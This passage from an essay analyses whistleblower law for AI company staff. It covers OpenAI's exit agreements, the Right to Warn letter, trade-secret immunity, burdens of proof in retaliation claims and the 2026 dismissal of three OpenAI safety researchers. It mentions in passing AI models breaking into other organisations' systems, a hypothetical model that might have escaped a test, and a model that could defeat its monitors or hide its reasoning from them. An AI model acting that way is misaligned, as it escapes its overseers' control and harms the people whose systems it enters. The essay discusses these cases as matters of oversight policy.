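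A narrower exclusion would protect the secret just as well. Staff could tell METR that a new model writes down less of its reasoning, and how much less, without explaining how it works. The company would have to say clearly that this is allowed, because employees who are unsure will probably keep quiet.

### Does only publicity work?

People who favour going public can point to several cases. The Transportation Security Administration reversed its decision within a day of MacLean's disclosure. Within days of press coverage, Microsoft blocked some of the prompts that Shane Jones had complained about internally for three months. Two OpenAI employees who warned executives privately about monitoring said the company added no security measures. After Coxon's post, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed slowing the most advanced research.

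Coxon's case is weaker evidence than it seems. The immediate response was mostly statements and letters, and several of the measures lawmakers mentioned predated his post. Six House members had proposed mandatory security audits in July, and the Senate majority leader was already working on an AI bill. California's governor signed a law on AI auditors the day after the post, but the Legislature had already passed it.

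Similar warnings had received much less attention. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million. Lichtenberg attributes the difference partly to public anger about data centres, which grew sharply in 2026, and also describes an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep repeating it. False warnings can spread this way as easily as true ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that the warning was right.

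The summer's breaches probably mattered more than the data centres. By September the public had learned from the companies' own announcements and METR's investigation that models from both companies had broken into other organisations' systems. Coxon drew attention to facts that others had already established. METR's president gave written testimony to the Senate about the same incidents on 30 September. Raising concerns privately also sometimes works. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns from its own researchers. Such successes seldom become public, so a list of famous cases will make publicity look more effective than it is.

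It seems right to treat publication as a last resort for confidential information but not for opinions. An employee who publishes a forecast exposes no one's secrets, and she shouldn't have to wait three months for a regulator before joining a public debate. An official or evaluator can often check confidential facts without exposing them to thieves. But employees still need a last resort, and at present a private-sector employee in the United States who has tried every official route and been ignored loses her protection if she then tells a journalist. Congress should adopt something like Article 15 of the EU Whistleblower Directive, with a fixed time limit that applies to every authority.

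### The engineer and the press

If the engineer in California gave her log to a newspaper, she would almost certainly have no whistleblower protection. She could publish an article arguing that companies should keep complete records of every test, provided she left out her own evidence, but her manager might still connect the article with her complaint.

If her company has an agreement like Anthropic's, she should talk to METR's on-site staff before she considers going to the press. The list of excluded subjects doesn't include gaps in a test log, and the evaluators may be able to open the missing records themselves. She should use a company-approved system for the conversation and keep a note of the policy that permits it.

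In London she could go further. She has already told her employer, which meets one of the conditions in section 43G. She could reasonably believe it substantially true that the log has a gap and shows an unexplained connection, but probably not that a model escaped. A tribunal would then ask whether it was reasonable to go to the press while the company said it was still reviewing the matter. If she had waited only a month or two, the tribunal might well decide that it was not.

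## Confidentiality agreements, trade secrets and classified information

An employee who may lawfully report a danger can still be penalized for what she discloses in the report. Confidentiality agreements, trade secret law and classification rules may each restrict that information, and a single test result can fall under all three.

| Kind of secrecy | Who sets it | Usual penalty for a breach | Who may still receive the information |
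|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The company, in an agreement the employee signs | Dismissal, a lawsuit, or loss of pay or shares | Officials, where a law overrides the contract |
| Trade secret | The law, for information that is valuable because rivals lack it and that the company takes reasonable steps to protect | A lawsuit, or prison in cases close to theft | Government officials and lawyers, for a suspected violation |
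| Classified or export-controlled | The government | Prosecution | Cleared people who need it, or people whom the export rules allow |

### OpenAI's exit agreements

A confidentiality clause covers facts that an employee learns at work. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism, even if it is true and reveals nothing secret. Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign an agreement containing both, with a lifelong ban on criticism. Kelsey Piper, who broke the story for Vox, wrote that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would breach it (quoted by Simon Willison). Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. HITB's *OpenAI backpedals on scandalous tactic to silence former employees* reports that staff had faced this choice since at least 2019 and had about a week to decide.

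Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He risked losing his equity by refusing to sign the company's exit agreement. Sayidali and colleagues value that equity at nearly $2 million, and *OpenAI Exodus* puts it at 85% of his family's net worth.

After Vox published the terms in mid-May, Sam Altman apologised. In a post reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Days later, Gizmodo reported that leaked documents containing the threat carried the signatures of Altman and other executives. His signature makes his account harder to accept, though it doesn't prove that he had read the clause.

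On 23 May OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed, so Kokotajlo should have kept his. It also released them from the ban on criticising the company unless the ban was mutual, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. Anyone whose agreement also barred OpenAI from criticising them may therefore still be bound by it.

OpenAI probably never took anyone's equity, but this is a weak defence. The threat worked if it kept people quiet, and the company had no reason to carry it out against people who said nothing.

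### The "Right to Warn" letter

Dropping the ban on criticism left the confidentiality clauses in place. On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 others published their open letter. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it. The Right to Warn letter asks companies to commit to four principles:

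1. They will not use agreements to prevent criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity or other benefits.
2. They will set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They will let current and former staff raise concerns with the public too, provided that trade secrets are protected.
4. They will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

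The fourth principle would require the most of companies, and none appears to have accepted it. The signers limited it by agreeing that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and should start with the anonymous process once an adequate one exists. This is close to the EU's rule on going public. The weakness is that the letter doesn't specify who would decide whether a process is adequate, and a company and a worried employee will often disagree.

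### The complaint to the SEC

SEC Rule 21F-17 is the main federal rule against contracts that silence whistleblowers. It forbids anyone to "impede an individual from communicating directly with the Commission staff" about a possible breach of securities law (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*). This includes threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement, except for most information covered by attorney-client confidentiality. The rule applies to both private and listed companies.

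In July 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers accused OpenAI of breaking this rule. Their law firm lists the alleged violations in KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024):

- The ban on criticism made no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
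- Staff had to keep the agreements themselves secret.
- Staff had to give up any reward for reporting.

The whistleblowers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a confidentiality clause and fine the company for each improper agreement. They also asked the SEC to make OpenAI tell past and present staff about the violations and their rights, and correct its culture of secrecy. Their letter became public because a congressional source gave it to the Washington Post.

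OpenAI replied that it had already voided the non-disparagement terms in May, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). The company also pointed to a policy that lets staff report to any government agency. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan (2024) asked about that policy in a letter to Altman: if the employee handbook and an employee's contract conflict, which one governs?

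The SEC appears to have announced no action against OpenAI, and neither side has published an outcome. In August 2024, Grassley asked the company to list any SEC investigations since 2023 and their results, but no answer to that question seems to be public. The agency may have closed the matter quietly or never opened an investigation.

Fixing its contracts would not by itself have protected OpenAI. In May 2026 the SEC penalised the retailer Foot Locker over agreements in which about 148 departing employees had signed away any whistleblower award, even though the company had removed that language two years earlier (*In re Foot Locker*, 2026). The SEC did not need to show that Foot Locker had enforced the clause or that the clause had deterred anyone, according to Regulatory Oversight's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026).

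But Foot Locker's penalty was only $148,000, or $1,000 a contract. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) notes that many earlier penalties were much higher. J.P. Morgan, for example, paid $18 million in 2024 over a secrecy clause in agreements with clients. At Foot Locker's rate, 1,000 improper agreements would cost OpenAI $1 million, about half of what Kokotajlo alone stood to lose. Every company in these cases has settled, so no court has ruled on whether such clauses impede whistleblowers.

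### Contract rules in SB 53 and the federal bill

Rule 21F-17 protects only conversations with the SEC about securities law. SB 53 covers more subjects. Under the text on FindLaw, a frontier developer may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a rule or contract that stops safety staff from making the reports the act protects. Because the ban covers enforcement, it should also apply to contracts staff signed before the law took effect. Developers also may not enter into contracts that stop safety staff from making reports protected by section 1102.5.

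Under the bill before the U.S. Congress, by contrast, no contract or company policy could waive an employee's rights. That includes agreements that force her into arbitration, in which a private arbitrator, usually behind closed doors, decides a dispute that would otherwise go to court. An employee who signed one could still take her complaint to the Labor Department and later to a jury. However, the bill sets no penalty for writing such a clause into a contract. Rule 21F-17 and SB 53 are right to forbid these contracts outright, because an employee who doesn't know that the clause is void may obey it.

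The three would have overridden OpenAI's 2024 agreement for some reports to officials, but a former employee who criticised the company in a newspaper would still have breached it.

### The trade secret immunity, word by word

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity for disclosing trade secrets to the government in some circumstances (18 U.S.C. § 1833(b)). Almost every phrase of the provision limits how AI staff can use it.

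| Words of the statute | What they mean for AI staff |
|---|---|
| "An individual" | Any person, including a contractor. An organisation such as METR is not an individual |
| "criminally or civilly liable under any Federal or State trade secret law" | No prosecution or lawsuit under those laws. The immunity does not mention breach of contract or computer crime |
| "for the disclosure of a trade secret" | Passing the secret on. The phrase does not mention taking it |
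| "in confidence" | No press, and no open hearing |
| "to a Federal, State, or local government official", even indirectly, or to a lawyer | The SEC, the state Attorney General or her own lawyer. Not METR, a journalist or the EU AI Office |
| "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating" | She could lose the immunity if she also used the files to bargain for a better severance deal |
| "a suspected violation of law" | Suspicion is enough, but it must be suspicion of lawbreaking |

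The 2016 wording replaced a version that covered only reports to a body with authority over the violation, so an employee who sends a trade secret to the wrong agency should now keep her immunity. She may also use trade secrets in court papers that she files under seal, including in a lawsuit over retaliation. Companies must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements. If they don't, they can still sue, but they can't recover extra damages or legal fees from an employee who did not get the notice.

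A federal court in Pennsylvania first granted the immunity in 2018, according to Winston & Strawn's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act*. A dismissed manager had sued for discrimination, and her former employer countered that she had given its trade secrets to her lawyer. The court held that the immunity covered the disclosure.

It is less clear whether the immunity protects someone who collects documents in order to report them. Pepper Hamilton (2019) discusses an employee who takes files, refuses to return them and claims immunity because he has disclosed them only to report a violation. The statute does not excuse "the unlawful access of material by unauthorized means".

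### Dangers that break no law

Suppose a safety researcher tells California's Attorney General that a planned model will be able to defeat the company's monitors, and explains the secret design that makes this possible. SB 53 may protect her from dismissal. But unless she suspects a violation, the trade secret immunity does not apply, and the company could try to sue her under federal law. She could argue that the lawsuit is retaliation, but a state statute can't block a federal claim. No court appears to have resolved this conflict. The federal AI bill does not mention trade secrets, so it would not resolve it either.

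Prosecution is much less likely, because the crime of stealing trade secrets requires an intent to economically benefit someone other than the owner, and a person making an honest report to an official has no such intent.

The gap may also be narrower than it looks, because a "violation of law" need not be a breach of an AI statute. SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face breach, but California has sued OpenAI over it under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, using a flawed environment and without proper oversight. If the courts accept that theory, much reckless but otherwise lawful testing would count as a suspected violation. Until then, an employee who reports such testing should cite these laws. A forecast about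 a model not yet built would probably still fall into the gap.

### Classified and export-controlled information

Most information held by AI companies is not classified, because the US government can normally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. Staff see classified material mainly when their company works for defence or intelligence agencies, or when officials test a model's knowledge of weapons. Nuclear weapons are an exception, because federal law restricts information about their design from the moment anyone creates it, even in a private laboratory. A tester who gets a model to produce a workable nuclear bomb design could be holding restricted data even if no official has seen it.

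Someone may receive classified information only if they have the right clearance, need it for their work and get it through an approved system. A hotline is not an approved system, even if the official who answers is cleared. It is a crime to pass national defence information to someone not entitled to it, and American courts have not accepted the public interest as a defence. These rules are strict because an uncleared recipient has nowhere safe to keep the information and may not recognise which detail would help an enemy.

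An employee with a classified concern can report it to the inspector general of the agency her company works for, or to cleared staff of a congressional committee. One federal statute protects defence contractors' employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, so they can have better protection than civilian colleagues, but they still have to use a cleared route. An employee who doesn't know one can tell an ordinary official that she has a classified concern and ask for a cleared contact, as long as she reveals nothing classified in asking.

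Export controls depend mainly on nationality rather than security clearance. They cover technology that companies may not send to certain countries without a licence. Showing it to a foreign citizen who is not a permanent resident can count as an export, even inside the United States. Reporting to a US agency does not raise this problem, but reporting to the EU AI Office or to an evaluator with foreign staff might. The Commerce Department put the weights of the most advanced closed models under these controls in January 2025, then announced in May that it would withdraw the rule. Staff should therefore check the current rules before sending anything technical abroad.

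### What the engineer can hand over

The engineer with the suspicious log works in California. The table covers the case where her company has an agreement like Anthropic's with METR. None of the information in the table is safe to give to the press.

| What she has | Internal channel | Attorney General | Congressional staff | METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own account of the entries and the gap | Yes | Yes | Yes, after legal advice | Yes |
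| The log itself | Yes | Yes, if she suspects a violation, and preferably through a lawyer | Only if a committee subpoenas it | Yes, on company systems |
| A map of the test network | To people who already have access | Only if the office asks, by a secure route | No | Probably, on company systems |
| The model's architecture | To people who already have access | Only if the suspected violation depends on it | No | No |
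| Classified test results | To cleared colleagues | No | To cleared staff, in a secure room | Only to cleared staff with approval |

She probably doesn't need to hand over the log. If she gives the Attorney General's lawyers the machine's name, the date and the times of the gap, they can ask for the original, and she avoids any argument about whether she was allowed to copy it.

Her colleague, who objects to a model that would reason in numbers no person can read, will find it harder to describe the danger without revealing the design. He can leave out how the model works and describe what the company would lose. For example, he could write that monitors can read all of the current model's reasoning but would be able to read only about a tenth of the new model's. He should also give the title of the internal document that explains the change. The introduction to the California Attorney General's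 complaint is a similar example. It describes missing safeguards, a flawed test environment and warning signs that OpenAI missed, but a rival would learn nothing useful from it about how OpenAI builds its models.

An official needs to know something about the design to judge whether another safeguard would make up for the loss of readable reasoning. Competitors might be interested to learn that a company is giving up readable reasoning, so even a version that leaves out the design belongs in a confidential report.

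### The companies' case for secrecy

AI companies argue that their secrets are unusually valuable and easy to steal. A thief can copy a model's weights in hours, and an engineer can explain a design idea in a short conversation. A court order cannot undo either leak. Drew's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that the laws could expose trade secrets.

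The threat to AI companies' confidential information is real. In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room to capture confidential discussions of the company's technology (Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*). Court filings also allege that he used an internal AI tool to search for documents about executives' trips to Saudi Arabia, his home country. The charges are unproven.

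But a confidentiality agreement will not deter someone willing to bug a conference room, and such a person has no use for a whistleblower hotline. Better access controls would do more to prevent theft. UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years* reports that staff had warned since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022 that colleagues with access to the source code could see details of projects unrelated to their work. OpenAI replies that it keeps its most sensitive work, including model weights, elsewhere under strict controls. Those warnings were disclosures about the risk of theft, so rules that discourage staff from speaking up can make theft easier.

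The argument that disclosure could expose secrets is stronger when the recipients are outside government, because they are often easier to hack and have fewer legal duties to keep secrets. Officials leak too, as the whistleblowers who complained to the SEC discovered. No public case appears to show a rival or a foreign state getting AI secrets from a report to a regulator, but insiders have made few such reports, so the lack of cases is only weak reassurance.

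None of this justifies a lifetime ban on criticism, which protects a company's reputation and not its technology. It also does not justify treating every incident as a secret. After OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers, Nolan (2026) observed in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

The strictness of secrecy rules should depend on the damage a leak would do. Weights, architecture and unfixed security holes need the tightest rules. The date of an incident, the fact that a monitor was off, or a decision to shorten a test rarely helps a thief, and staff should be free to give such facts to any official or approved evaluator. Results from tests of a model's weapons capabilities are harder to classify, because a score can warn the public while the prompts that produced it could help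 an attacker. Companies could settle most of these cases in advance by listing what staff may share and with whom, so that employees with concerns would not have to guess.

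## Retaliation and how it is proved

Suppose the engineer's company in California dismisses her six weeks after she reported the suspicious log. The company says it dismissed her for searching records she had no permission to open. The dispute will be about why she was dismissed, and the result may depend on who has to prove what.

### The steps of a claim

Retaliation claims under most American whistleblower laws have the same five steps.

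1. **Protected disclosure.** The employee told someone the law lists about a subject the law covers, and she had good enough grounds.
2. **Knowledge.** The people who punished her knew of the disclosure or suspected it. Her manager heard about the log from her, so this step is easy for the internal report. It is harder for her call to the Attorney General's hotline, which keeps names confidential. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code helps a little, since it also protects someone whom the company merely believes has made a report or may make one.
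3. **Harm.** Dismissal plainly counts. The federal bill also covers threats, harassment and blacklisting, including after the job has ended.
4. **Link.** The disclosure played a part in the company's decision.
5. **Defence.** The company may still win if it proves that it would have done the same thing without the disclosure.

The engineer bears the burden on the first four steps, and the company bears it on the last.

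### The contributing-factor test

The bill before the U.S. Congress takes its burdens of proof from section 42121(b) of title 49 of the US Code, which protects airline staff who report safety problems. The employee must show it is more likely than not that her disclosure was a contributing factor, meaning that it played some part in the employer's decision, alone or with other reasons. The employer must then show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have made the same decision without the disclosure. That standard has no official percentage, but it is well above "more likely than not" and below the criminal standard of "beyond reasonable doubt".

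Suppose a judge finds that the engineer's report played a small part in her dismissal, but thinks there is a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway for searching the records. The company would win under the ordinary civil standard but would probably lose under section 42121(b).

The Supreme Court made it easier for employees to prove retaliation in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024). Trevor Murray wrote research reports on mortgage-backed securities for UBS, and federal rules required him to certify that they reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant them. The supervisor soon recommended removing him, and UBS dismissed him in February 2012, citing cost cuts. A jury awarded him about $900,000, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the jury had not had to find that UBS acted with "retaliatory intent". The Supreme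 Court unanimously held that he did not need to prove such intent. A manager can therefore break the law by dismissing someone as "difficult" for making a report, even if the manager sincerely believes that this is not retaliation.

But the disclosure must actually have affected the decision. In 2025 the same appeals court ordered a new trial because the judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" UBS's decision.

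*Murray* interpreted the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which applies the airline whistleblower law's burdens of proof both in court and at the Labor Department. The AI bill expressly applies them only to complaints at the Department. An employee may move to federal court if the Department has not decided within 180 days, and a company could argue there that she must prove she would have kept her job if she had not made the disclosure. Adding a sentence to the bill that applies the same burdens in court would remove the doubt.

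| Law | What the employee must prove about the link | What the employer must then prove |
|---|---|---|
| Federal bill | The disclosure contributed to the decision | By clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted anyway |
| California, section 1102.5 and SB 53 | Same | Same |
| New York, section 740 | The employer acted because of the disclosure | The statute sets no special burden |
| EU Directive | Only that she reported and then suffered harm | That it had duly justified grounds |
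| United Kingdom, dismissal | The disclosure was the only or main reason | Its reason for the dismissal, if she has two years' service |

California's Supreme Court confirmed in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022) that an employee need not show that the company's stated reason is false, which matters when the company also has a genuine complaint about her. California also presumes retaliation if the employer acts against an employee within 90 days of a report that section 1102.5 protects, so the six-week gap in the engineer's case would help her. The British rule is much harder on her, because an employer with two real reasons wins if the disclosure was the lesser one.

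### Why the recipient can decide the case

In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), a property company dismissed Paul Somers, a vice president, after he told senior managers, but not the SEC, that he suspected breaches of securities law. He sued under the Dodd-Frank Act, which offers double back pay and direct access to federal court. The Supreme Court ruled against him because the act defines a whistleblower as someone who has reported to the SEC. Sarbanes-Oxley covers reports to managers, but Somers had missed its 180-day deadline for complaining to the Labor Department. If he had sent the same facts to the SEC before the company dismissed him, he would have had a claim under Dodd-Frank.

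The federal AI bill avoids this problem by protecting reports to managers, officials and Congress on the same terms. But it would not protect an employee who made an accurate report to a journalist or an outside evaluator, even if the retaliation were obvious.

### What a successful claim is worth

Suppose the engineer earned $600,000 a year and spends 18 months without work. Her lost pay is $900,000.

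| Law | Remedies | Her lost pay, before interest |
|---|---|---|
| Federal bill | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, damages and legal costs | $1.8 million |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Reinstatement, back pay with interest, damages and legal costs | $900,000 |
| California, by lawsuit | Lost pay, other damages, legal fees, and a court order against the employer | $900,000 |
| New York, section 740 | Reinstatement or future pay, lost pay, a penalty of up to $10,000, and punitive damages for wilful retaliation | $900,000 |

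These estimates are high because courts normally subtract what a dismissed employee earns elsewhere, and AI companies compete hard for engineers. If she found a job at $500,000 after six months, her loss over the 18 months would be $400,000, which doubles to $800,000. AI companies also provide much of their pay as shares, and the bill doesn't specify whether "back pay" includes shares that would have vested.

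The penalties that go with these awards are small. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California caps its administrative penalty for retaliation at $10,000 per violation. That is 0.002% of $500 million, the yearly revenue above which a developer counts as "large", and a hundredth of the maximum penalty for breaking SB 53's transparency rules. A lawsuit is the main deterrent, partly because the company may have to hand over its internal messages about the employee.

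Lawsuits are slow. Murray was still waiting for a final result 13 years after UBS dismissed him. SB 53 lets a court order a company to stop retaliating while a case continues. Under the airline procedure, the Labor Department can order an employer to reinstate someone early in a case, and the order takes effect even if the employer objects. The same procedure allows only 90 days to file a complaint, and the AI bill sets no other deadline for that step, so an employee who waits for her company to explain itself could lose her claim.

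### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI confirmed on 1 October 2026 that it had dismissed three people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR in its investigation of the Hugging Face breach, which Mikita Balesni had also worked on. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

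All three wanted models to keep writing out their reasoning where people can read it. In August, Hindustan Times reports, Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a proposal for companies to agree to avoid designs that hide this reasoning. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also shared a version without company secrets with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research.

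On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused". Within weeks the company told staff it was investigating a leak.

Security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected that Greenblatt was behind the leak and wanted to read what the three had written to him on Signal. They found that some of the researchers had set those chats to delete messages automatically. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

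By their accounts, each heard a different reason. Korbak says the head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR. He says he got no details and nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says he heard that he was "speaking too much" to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. Wang says she was told it was because she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email.

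OpenAI says it fired all three for breaking clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that each had done so more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It told the Journal that nobody had approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. In a 9 October statement reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), its research leaders described "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the researchers had published. They said the company forgives good-faith mistakes and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that they would generally keep individual employment matters private.

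The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. In their letter of 8 October, they deny being The Information's source and say they coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Wang says OpenAI gave her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, and that she asked it to remove the access nearly a year earlier. She says she opened one sensitive email by mistake in September, reported it at once and told nobody what was in it. OpenAI replied that it had no problem with the access itself, but did not say what it did object to. Greenblatt also denies leaking to the press.

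Neither side has published the evidence that would settle the dispute. OpenAI has fair reasons not to describe an employee's alleged misconduct in public, including the risk of a lawsuit. Those reasons don't explain why, according to the researchers, it would not give them its findings privately in writing. Balesni publicly invited it to do so.

In mid-November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that all three researchers objected that the terms fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. By early December none of the three had announced a lawsuit or official complaint. That proves little, because California generally allows three years to sue, and the questions that 20 House Democrats sent to OpenAI could still bring out more facts.

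### The researchers' case, step by step

The table assumes that California law governs their contracts.

| Step | Reported and undisputed | Disputed or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Protected disclosure | They raised concerns inside the company about designs that hide a model's reasoning | Whether those concerns pointed to a breach of law or a catastrophic risk |
| Knowledge | Pachocki belonged to the Slack channel where Balesni posted Greenblatt's similar proposal | Who decided on the dismissals, and what they knew |
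| Harm | OpenAI dismissed all three | Nothing |
| Link | The dismissals came within two months of the August proposal | Whether other people under investigation kept their jobs, and why |
| Defence | OpenAI has rules on confidential information and was looking for a leak | What each researcher did, and whether OpenAI dismisses others for the same thing |

The first step is the weakest, for the same reasons as with the engineer's colleague who objects to a similar design. The researchers would need to have reported a suspected breach of OpenAI's safety framework or a believable route to a catastrophe. Balesni had written publicly that AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone. That easily meets the casualty threshold, but a court would probably look for a danger from a particular model.

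Their conversations with METR and Greenblatt don't help, because neither is a listed recipient. So even if Korbak's account of his dismissal is true, it may not describe illegal retaliation. He would have a stronger case relying on what he told managers, including his complaint that METR would get too little access.

If the researchers got past the first step, their position would improve a lot. The timing fits California's 90-day presumption, and OpenAI would have to prove its reasons to a high standard. It presumably has email logs, Slack messages and notes of the phone checks. The deleted Signal messages would hurt both sides, since neither could show whether they contained secrets.

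The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees who used disappearing messages for work. Korbak calls such messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. If OpenAI knew that employees who had no quarrel with it used them, but took no action against them, its stated grounds would look selective. If it had dismissed people outside the safety teams for the same conduct, the researchers' case would be much weaker.

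### Earlier dismissals at AI companies

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that nobody outside the company knew what the information was. Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling future superintelligent systems, later said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI needed better protection against espionage, and had shared it with the board after a major security incident. He says human resources gave him an official warning for doing so, and that investigators later questioned him about his views on safety and his team's loyalty, as summarised in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*.

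He says the alleged leak was a safety planning document that he had sent to three outside researchers after removing what he thought was sensitive. OpenAI has said that the concerns he took to the board did not lead to his dismissal.

If the federal bill were law, Aschenbrenner would have a stronger initial case than the 2026 researchers. The bill covers security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, and he had taken his warning to the board. A written warning for sharing the memo, if it exists, would also directly link his disclosure to the company's action against him, and employees rarely have such evidence. The last step looks similar in both cases, since the company pointed to contacts with outsiders and the employee replied that he had removed the secrets first.

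According to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive, a vice president in charge of product policy, in January 2026, accusing her of sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation false. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, and OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. A court could examine the discrimination allegation separately, because whether she discriminated against a colleague doesn't depend on whether she was right about the product. Such a separation is harder when the alleged misconduct is a conversation about safety.

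Employees who collect evidence for a complaint can give their employer an independent reason to dismiss them, even if the complaint is strong. Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential documents and colleagues' private data out of its systems. According to press reports, she had been searching her messages for signs that the company had discriminated against her colleague Timnit Gebru.

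### Mixed motives and honest leak inquiries

Companies are entitled to investigate leaks, and AI companies have more reason than most to do so. California generally forbids employers to demand access to personal accounts, but makes an exception for content they reasonably believe is relevant to a misconduct investigation. A lawful investigation conducted in good faith can therefore still lead to the dismissal of a company's most vocal critics.

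All three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed were outspoken about safety, which looks suspicious. How suspicious it is depends on the group the inquiry picked them from. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one employee in ten is outspoken. The chance that three employees picked at random would all be outspoken is one in 1,000. But a leak inquiry doesn't pick at random from the whole staff. If it looks only at 20 people who chatted with a certain outside safety researcher, and 15 of them are outspoken, the chance that three people picked at random from that group would all be outspoken is about 40%.

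So the identity of the three is weaker evidence of retaliation than it seems. OpenAI also doesn't appear to have dismissed people just for signing July's call to slow AI development, which is some evidence against retaliation. Nearly 400 of its staff signed, according to the researchers' letter, as reported in The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*.

A company that wanted to remove a critic could open a leak inquiry, search widely and find some breach, since few employees follow every rule on messaging apps. Most managers in such a case probably would not think they were retaliating. They might trust a critic less, read her messages less charitably and take seriously a lapse they would forgive in someone else. The contributing-factor test suits such cases because it depends on whether the disclosure affected the decision, not on whether anybody was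 malicious. Balesni allowed for an innocent explanation, hoping that it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

Employers object that this test makes critics impossible to fire, because a researcher who expects to lose her job could file a safety complaint first, and the company would then have to justify firing her to a high standard. The worry has some force, but an employer can meet the standard if it began its investigation before the complaint, applied a written rule and treated other people the same way. The standard is harder to meet if the company relies on a general loss of trust, which the complaint may have caused. "Trust" was one of the main words in OpenAI's public explanation, so a court would want to know why the company lost it.

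### Evidence of a chilling effect

In their letter, the researchers argue that dismissals "executed and communicated so abruptly" have made colleagues afraid to speak. Wang also fears that staff will be too scared to tell outside auditors what is happening. This evidence comes from three people with a grievance, and some of it concerns what others told them in private. It is plausible, and people outside the company have little else to go on. OpenAI's current staff have said almost nothing in public about the dismissals, as thezvi observed, but their silence could reflect fear, agreement with the company or caution about a colleague's privacy.

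Even a justified dismissal can deter other staff from speaking up if the reason for it is unclear. If they know only that a colleague talked to an evaluator and lost the company's trust, they can't tell what she did wrong, so the safest course is to stop talking to evaluators. The letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Written rules would take the company little effort and would reveal nothing about the three.

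OpenAI could provide better evidence by publishing how many safety concerns staff raised each month through its internal channels, from well before the dismissals until well after. A sharp drop in October would support the researchers, unless something else explained it. A steady count would be somewhat reassuring, but it would not show whether staff had switched from signed reports to anonymous ones, so the company should count the two separately.

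## How recipients test an unconfirmed claim

An employee's legal protection depends mostly on what she believed and whom she told. The recipient of her report has to decide whether the danger is real, usually with very little evidence, but at first only needs to decide whether the claim is worth checking.

### What makes a report credible

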